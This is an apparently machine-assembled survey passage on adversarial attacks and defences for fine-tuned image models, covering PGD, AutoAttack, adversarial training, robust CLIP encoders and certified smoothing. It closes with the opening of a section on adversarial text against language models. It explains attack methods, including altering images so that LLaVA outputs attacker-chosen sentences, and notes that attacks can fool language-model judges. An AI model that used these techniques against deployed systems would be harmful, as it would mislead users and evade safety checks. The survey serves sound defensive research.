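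## How vulnerable are fine-tuned image models to adversarial attack?

Someone who has a fine-tuned image model's weights can make it fail on most images with changes that people would not notice, unless developers have trained it to resist attacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, until it classified about 90% of new photographs correctly. An attacker who could change each colour value by at most 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, cut the model's accuracy to about 10%.

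### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained such failures with a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score $s(x)$, whose sign decides the class. If an attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the most they can lower the score is

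$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big(s(x+\delta)-s(x)\big) = -\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

They do this by lowering every value with a positive weight and raising every value with a negative one.

Suppose an image has 10,000 values, each measured in standard deviations, and that the values vary independently, though real pixels do not. Each value averages 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, so a single value identifies the class only 51.2% of the time. A classifier that gives every value a weight of 0.01 has an average score of +3 for the first class, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

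The absolute weights sum to 100, so an attacker who lowers every value by 0.06 lowers the score by 6, from an average of +3 to −3, and accuracy on that class falls to 0.1%. If pixel values usually vary by about 60 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, this change is less than 4 steps. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.06, so a model can tolerate camera noise and still fail under attack. Larger images make the attack easier. With four times as many values, each could be half as informative for the same accuracy, and half the change would reverse the score.

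Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits, because the originals are almost purely black and white.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for many small effects to add up as they do in a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly in adversarial directions than in random ones, so the exact formula for linear models does not carry over to deep networks. Small effects can still add up, as long as the attacker can work out which way to push each value.

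### Fragile features that carry real information

Weak signals like those in the example could be accidents of the training set. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that many of them are not. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful when it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful when it still does so after the attacker's worst change:

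$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but a small adversarial change to the input can undo that agreement. Every value in the linear example is non-robust, because a change of 0.06 shifts its average agreement with the label from +0.03 to −0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from such features alone. They picked a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that people see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

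When they picked the target classes at random, the new network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people see in these images would misclassify ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify unaltered images.

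Unlike the spurious features in earlier sections, non-robust features still predict the correct label on new photographs from the same source. Standard training does not discourage a model from using them. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, standard training produced a much more robust network.

Some adversarial examples do not depend on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, and a new network trained on these cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

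### Measuring robust accuracy

Measuring vulnerability starts with a norm bound, which limits the size of the change $\delta$ an attacker can make to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. An attacker who spread the $\ell_2$ limit evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image could change each by about 2.3/255.

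The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the $\ell_\infty$ bound as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows which way to change each value to raise the loss $L$, and each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back inside the set $S$ of allowed changes. Li and colleagues used 15 steps of 0.25/255 with a limit of 1/255.

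An attack can miss harmful changes, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing the exact value for perturbations of bounded size is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that gradient-based attacks seldom miss a much more harmful change, though an isolated one could still exist.

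PGD can also fail when the model assigns the correct class a probability close to 1. The usual loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is that probability, and its gradient shrinks to almost zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD effective.

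They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each model:

1. PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes and the usual loss
2. the same attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries

AutoAttack runs a series of attacks, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an adaptive attack, designed for a specific defense, may lower accuracy further.

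The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to compare models under fixed perturbation limits. It excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation while classifying, because these properties can defeat standard attacks without making a model robust. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes a network with standard training for comparison, which has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy under either limit. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but the leaderboard lists 44.04% because it uses a better attack.

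Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives averages for the 186 defended models on the leaderboard.

| Dataset | Limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

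The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $\ell_\infty$ limit has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of these small photographs under attack.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues attacked models repeatedly during fine-tuning, as often as every 50 steps at the start, because testing only the finished model would not show when it became vulnerable. All 231 of their models started from the same pretrained network, ViT-Base. Some were from the DomainNet experiment described earlier, but the adversarial tests used five other datasets.

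On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell steadily to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps and stayed high. The initial rise is expected because the new head starts out random and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The later decline is more informative because the model lost more than half of its robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy.

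The decline in robust accuracy depended on the task. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable on CIFAR-10 while clean accuracy gained its last 2 points, but it fell sharply on Caltech-256, CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (breeds) as clean accuracy gained its last 10 points. Li and colleagues point out that the ten CIFAR-10 classes all appear in the pretraining data, while telling 200 bird species apart depends on finer details.

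They suggest that the model first adapts its pretrained features, which are relatively robust on the new task, and later picks up non-robust features from the fine-tuning data. This explanation fits the timing and the differences between tasks, but they did not measure which features the models used, and they acknowledge that it is hard to separate what a model learned from each dataset. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could test this. If the explanation is right, a new network should learn more about the task from images altered to fool the finished model than from images altered to fool the model at step 400.

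Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, using a linear classifier much like the one above. Pretraining supplies weights for $d$ weak features and fine-tuning updates $k$ weights. If $\eta$ is how far each feature's average differs from zero, they calculate that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

Updating more weights would then let the classifier use weaker features, which an attacker can reverse with smaller changes. But the calculation counts the $k$ updates as $k$ new, independent features, whereas in their model the updates apply to features the classifier already uses. Full fine-tuning, where $k = d$, would just double every weight. This changes no prediction, so it cannot make the classifier easier to attack. Their experiments don't support the formula either, since the finished models' robustness did not consistently follow the number of trainable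 parameters.

### Seven fine-tuning methods compared

Besides full fine-tuning, linear probing and LoRA, Li and colleagues tested four methods that train few parameters. BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants added inside each layer. Adapter inserts small trainable layers into the frozen network, and Compacter does the same with fewer parameters. IA³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals.

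Each method's score was the area under a curve of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached at any point in fine-tuning. If one checkpoint had both the highest clean accuracy, at 90%, and the highest robust accuracy, at 25%, the score would be about 0.23.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
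| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit comes first or second on every dataset. Compacter is slightly ahead of it on the three harder datasets but well behind on CIFAR-10. The scores include no measure of variation between runs, so differences of 0.01 may be due to chance.

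Li and colleagues conclude that methods which update the layers in or around attention, which relates image regions to each other, keep a better balance than full fine-tuning. Their scores only partly support this. LoRA and Adapter both update these layers, but they have the two lowest scores on Caltech-256, below full fine-tuning. Some percentages in the paper's text also don't match the scores. The text lists Compacter as 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the scores give 24% there and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs.

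The areas also overstate how robust every method would be in practice. They include early checkpoints that a developer would find only by attacking the model during training, and stopping there would usually reduce clean accuracy. The attacker's changes to each image were also limited to an eighth of the size usually allowed for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues tested one pretrained network, and they used only one attack, PGD, so the true robust accuracies could be lower. The choice of fine-tuning method changes how vulnerable a model is, but none of the seven methods provides a real defence.

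### Attacks made with the public base model

Li and colleagues assume the attacker has the fine-tuned weights, which a company may keep secret. But many fine-tuned models start from a public model. If fine-tuning leaves most of the features similar, an image alteration that disrupts the public model's features may also disrupt those of the models fine-tuned from it.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who had the public model and the images to alter, but not the fine-tuned weights. The average attack success rate was above 90% across three pretraining methods, three fine-tuning schemes and ten datasets. Changes to the images were limited to 10/255, ten times the limit used by Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' Caltech-256 experiment, accuracy fell from 90% to 10%, which is a success rate of 89%. Access to the fine-tuned weights may therefore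 let an attacker do similar damage with much smaller changes, although the comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and data.

An attacker may not need much information about the new task either. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that attacks designed on a pretrained model worked well on models for other datasets, and that the attacker's choice of substitute data made little difference. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) extended such attacks on CLIP and similar models beyond classification to captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation. Most of this work counts any wrong answer as a success. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets the harder goal of making the model give a specific answer chosen by the attacker.

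These results show that a public base model is enough for an effective attack, but they don't show how much risk it adds, because alterations often transfer between independently trained networks too. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to shared non-robust features. They found that the network designs that learned best from their relabelled images were also fooled most often by alterations made on another network. Measuring the added risk would require attacking the same fine-tuned model with alterations made on its own base model, then with alterations made on an unrelated one.

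*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that starting from a public pretrained network improved a fine-tuned model's accuracy and its resistance to attackers who have the final weights, but exposed it to attacks made with the original network. The paper also warns that an attacker could publish a pretrained model to attack models that others build from it.

Fine-tuned models seem more vulnerable to attacks made with their base model when they stay close to it. Zheng and colleagues found that methods that train few parameters left models more exposed to these attacks than full fine-tuning did. The previous section recommended staying close to the pretrained model to handle distribution shift, but doing so may make these attacks more effective. Developers who build on a public model should therefore include attacks made with that model in any robustness test, even if they keep the fine-tuned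 weights secret.

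## Which adversarial defences for image models have held up?

Most defences that independent researchers have re-tested turned out to be weak or useless. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, is the main exception, but it takes a lot of computing power and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but only against small changes of one kind.

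### Defences that hid the gradient

Attacks such as PGD use the model's gradient to find changes to an image that cause errors. Gradient masking occurs when a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, but such changes would still cause errors. The attack then fails to find them, so the model looks more robust than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine ICLR 2018 defences that were all claimed to be robust against attackers who know the whole model. Seven relied on gradient masking. Of these, some included a processing step with no usable gradient, some changed the image at random, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded.

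Attacks adapted to each design reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences that masked gradients, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, which its designers had tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, consistent with what they had reported.

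Athalye and colleagues list results that suggest an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attacker who sees only the model's answers does better than one who has its weights.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the attack success rate.
- Some accuracy remains even with no limit, when the attacker could replace the whole picture.

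A defence can pass all of these checks and still be weak.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most had added no robustness over a baseline model.

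Breaking these defences took no new techniques, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many defence designers had reused an attack built for someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. Others had attacked only part of the system, or had maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error. Several had combined their idea with adversarial training but got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack they used during training was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own.

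The defence k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, has a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a longer attack. Because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness in this way, RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model next to its AutoAttack score.

A more recent case, MeanSparse, changes a figure from the previous section. This add-on suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained model. It seems to improve every model below under AutoAttack, but under an attack that takes the add-on into account, each model is slightly less robust than without it.

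| Adversarially trained model | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is therefore too high, and the record is 73.71%. Bunzel's best ImageNet figure, 62.12% at a limit of 4/255, may also be too high, because it too is an AutoAttack score for a model with MeanSparse.

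### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss directly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker chooses the change $\delta$, and the developer chooses the weights $\theta$. Each training step approximates the inner maximum by attacking a batch of images with several steps of PGD, using the model's current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because every step makes new attacks, it is not enough for the model to learn to resist one fixed set of altered images.

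On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 73.71%, and clean accuracy has risen from 87.14% to 93.68%. The best CIFAR-100 model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, since its newest model in July 2026 dated from 2024, according to Bunzel.

The record CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They report that training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per step as normal training. Training their model on 300 million synthetic images took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and tiny images.

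More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and predict, by extrapolation, that robust accuracy will level off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A limit of 8/255 therefore sometimes lets an attacker change what the picture shows, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target.

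Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the RobustBench models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate. When only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others barely change. The ImageNet gap may be an underestimate, because the ordinary networks used an older training recipe.

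### Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model adversarially, but fine-tuning is much cheaper. The obvious approach, robust fine-tuning, takes a pretrained model and applies adversarial training on the new task. Several researchers have argued that this works only if the pretrained model is already robust. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, describe three such methods:

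- TWINS (2023) uses two networks with shared weights, one tracking the statistics of the pretraining data and the other those of the new data. The paper calls robust pretraining "indispensable".
- AutoLoRa (2024) learns from clean images through a separate LoRA branch, and gave its worst results with an ordinary pretrained model.
- RoLi (2024) fits the head first by adversarial linear probing, which failed badly on ordinary features.

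Ngnawé and colleagues confirmed the problem with ordinary pretrained models but found a way to reduce it. When they attacked the training images at full strength from the first epoch, the models were slow to start learning the task. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 of 50 for everyday objects, epoch 25 for car models and only after epoch 30 for aircraft. Longer delays correlated with larger losses of clean accuracy, with a coefficient above 0.9.

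Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and raises the attack limit gradually. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target limit, the limit at epoch $t$ is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2,\end{cases}$$

with $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. They tested it on six pretrained models and five tasks. The table shows some of the results at 4/255.

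| Pretrained model and task | Clean, fixed limit | Robust, fixed limit | Clean, scheduled | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, aircraft | 6.4% | 2.8% | 58.6% | 13.2% |
| Swin, cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| ConvNeXt, everyday objects | 83.3% | 61.5% | 89.4% | 61.5% |
| ViT, dog breeds | 56.4% | 20.0% | 70.7% | 15.7% |

Scheduling raised clean accuracy in every case, but at 4/255 it lowered robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations of model and task. At 8/255, where a fixed limit usually failed altogether, it lowered robust accuracy in only 3. The gradual increase matters because models that switched abruptly from no attack to full strength usually lost what they had learned and did not recover.

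To combine clean and robust accuracy in one number, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all limits from zero to the target:

$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\text{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon.$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at 2/255 and 20% at 4/255. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average of 70% over the first half of the range and 40% over the second, so expected robustness is 55%.

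Scheduling gave higher expected robustness in all 60 comparisons, including a rise from 4.5% to 35.0% for ViT on aircraft. But expected robustness is calculated as if attackers chose the size of their changes at random, when a determined attacker would use the largest change allowed. For ViT on dog breeds, expected robustness rose from 36.9% to 41.6% while accuracy against the largest allowed changes fell by more than four points. The measure suits a system that handles mostly clean images and few attacks, and should not replace robust accuracy where attacks are the main concern.

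Robust pretraining still helps a great deal, though it is not essential. On aircraft at 4/255, an ordinary Swin model with scheduling reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy, while a robustly pretrained Swin model with a fixed limit reached 74.0% and 56.5%. Across four architectures, robust pretraining raised robust accuracy on this task by 24 to 31 points.

Cars are an exception, with the ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt scoring 74.1% and the best of the four robustly pretrained models 68.4%. CLIP's web data probably included many captioned photographs of cars, so relevant pretraining may sometimes make up for a lack of robustness. All of these robust accuracies come from a single ten-step attack, and full AutoAttack would probably lower them.

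A developer who needs robust accuracy should therefore start from a robust pretrained model if a suitable one exists. Scheduling is less useful with such a model, since it lowered the robust Swin model's accuracy under attack from 56.5% to 49.9%. Without one, scheduling is much safer than attacking at full strength from the start.

### Robust CLIP encoders

For CLIP, developers want a single robust image encoder that works on tasks it was never tuned for. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compare two ways of making one. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, applies adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier on ImageNet, using the class captions as the answers. FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean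 one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

FARE applies the feature penalty used against distribution shift to adversarially perturbed images. It is designed to preserve all of CLIP's original features, whereas TeCoA adjusts them only to separate ImageNet's classes and so can distort them for other classes. Each method takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

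The table gives results for a large CLIP model. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets on which nobody had tuned it.

| Encoder and training limit | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other tasks, clean | Other tasks, 2/255 | Other tasks, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
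| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Much of the robustness carries over to new tasks. FARE's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher than TeCoA's on the other tasks. It is much less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet itself. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 on the other tasks comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, where it scores 50% with or without an attack, as would a model that always gave the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average 31%.

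Robust encoders also protect larger systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP as its image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six particular sentences, such as false advice to sell stocks, by altering 25 images for each. At a limit of 2/255, they succeeded all 150 times with the original encoder and never with either robust encoder. No attempt succeeded at 4/255 with the encoders trained at that limit. However, LLaVA's average score on clean captioning and question tasks dropped from 76.2 to 65.0 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

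However, making a model produce a particular sentence is harder than making it answer wrongly. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered the same FARE system's average score to 36.2 at 2/255 and 26.3 at 4/255.

### What the newer CLIP methods add

At least half a dozen methods have since reported improvements on TeCoA and FARE. The broadest recent comparison is by Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, who introduce a method called TRAG. They tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet with each method and tested it at 2/255. Leaving out ImageNet, their published scores give these averages over 15 datasets:

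| Method | What it preserves from the original model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | Nothing explicitly | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| FARE | Features | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| PMG-AFT | Answer probabilities | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | Which image regions match the text | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | Features, with training on detailed captions | 56.1% | 30.2% |
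| AGFT | Softened answer probabilities | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | Features, mainly in directions related to meaning | 58.8% | 34.7% |

The two most robust methods both come from Cui and colleagues, who tested them with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, at 20 steps each, so an independent test would be useful. TRAG's central idea, its weighted penalty, seems to contribute little. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on the features and changed nothing else in the training, average accuracy over all 16 datasets fell by only 0.9 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE therefore seems to come from combining a feature penalty with a classification loss.

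Gains reported in separate papers have not always held up. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that TGA-ZSR improved robust accuracy over FARE by 23.84%, but the two methods perform about equally in Cui and colleagues' comparison. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) points to a possible reason. The TGA-ZSR experiments used Tiny-ImageNet, a small set of low-resolution images, and the same settings work less well on ImageNet. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE at 1/255, but other researchers have not yet confirmed this result.

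Two other papers question the data and the attacks used in training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper on FLYP, argues that tuning on a classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's pretraining and limits how well robustness transfers. Cui and colleagues tested AdvFLYP, a method that follows CLIP's pretraining more closely, after training it on captioned web images. It averaged 29.0% robust accuracy, while FARE, trained on the same images, averaged 30.1%, so the choice of data alone does not explain which methods transfer well. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finds that attacks built from a single caption template may not fool CLIP when richer descriptions replace the template, so a model trained on such attacks can be less robust than it appears.

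The averages also combine very different results across tasks. With TRAG, attacks reversed only 15% of the correct answers on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as cars and birds. They reversed about 75% on the tasks of identifying car models and aircraft types, where robust accuracy was 11.4% and 3.5% respectively. On satellite images, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 43.7% to 22.8%. A robust encoder is a reasonable starting point for tasks with broad, everyday categories, but specialist tasks still need robust fine-tuning on their own data.

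### Certified defences

A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. One small network on RobustBench has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, works with much larger networks. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ norm smaller than

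$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. For any underlying network, a shift of length $r$ cannot lower the top answer's probability below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, that bound falls to 50% at $r=0.64$. The runner-up's probability can rise to at most 50% over the same distance, so it cannot overtake the top answer before then.

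No future attack can break this guarantee within its threat model, because the proof covers every change inside the radius. RobustBench exempts defences with such proofs from its general warning about randomised models. In practice, a program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. Even with a cautious estimate, there is a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong. Each certified answer also requires running the network many times.

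The radius is also small. A change with a norm of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 3/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change with the same norm alters each value by only about 0.4/255.

A certificate does not cover a change of 0.7, a rotated image or a sticker on the object. It also does not guarantee that the answer is right. If a network mistakes a waterbird for a landbird because of the trees behind it, and consistently makes the same mistake when the image is noisy, smoothing will certify the wrong answer.

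## How well do fine-tuned language models withstand adversarial text?

Ordinary fine-tuning gives language models little protection against adversarial text, even when the attacker can add only a few words. Adversarial training makes attacks less successful and more resource-intensive, but attackers who adapt to it still often succeed. Separate fine-tuned classifiers that screen a chat model's conversations have resisted attacks better, although most of the evidence comes from the company that built them.

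### What an attacker can change in a text

Text consists of tokens, and an attacker can swap, add or delete a token but cannot change one slightly. Text therefore has no natural counterpart to the limit of 8/255 on each colour value in an image. Gradients are also less useful, because they predict the effect of tiny changes and every change to a token is large. An attacker cannot try every option either, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{47}$ strings.

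A small edit can also change the right answer. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" leaves a film review negative, but replacing it with "superb" may make it positive. Researchers therefore have to check that the original label still applies, as well as count the edits. Early tests of models such as BERT relied heavily on word substitution. The best known are TextFooler, an attack that uses near-synonyms, and AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered examples from standard language tasks.

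Tests of chat models usually let the attacker write any text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that this makes defences harder to compare, and that success is harder to define when the goal is a "harmful" answer instead of a wrong label. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. This judge may count any answer except a refusal as harmful, or the attack may fool it too. A defence that used the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score even if harmful answers got through.

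### Model size and attack compute

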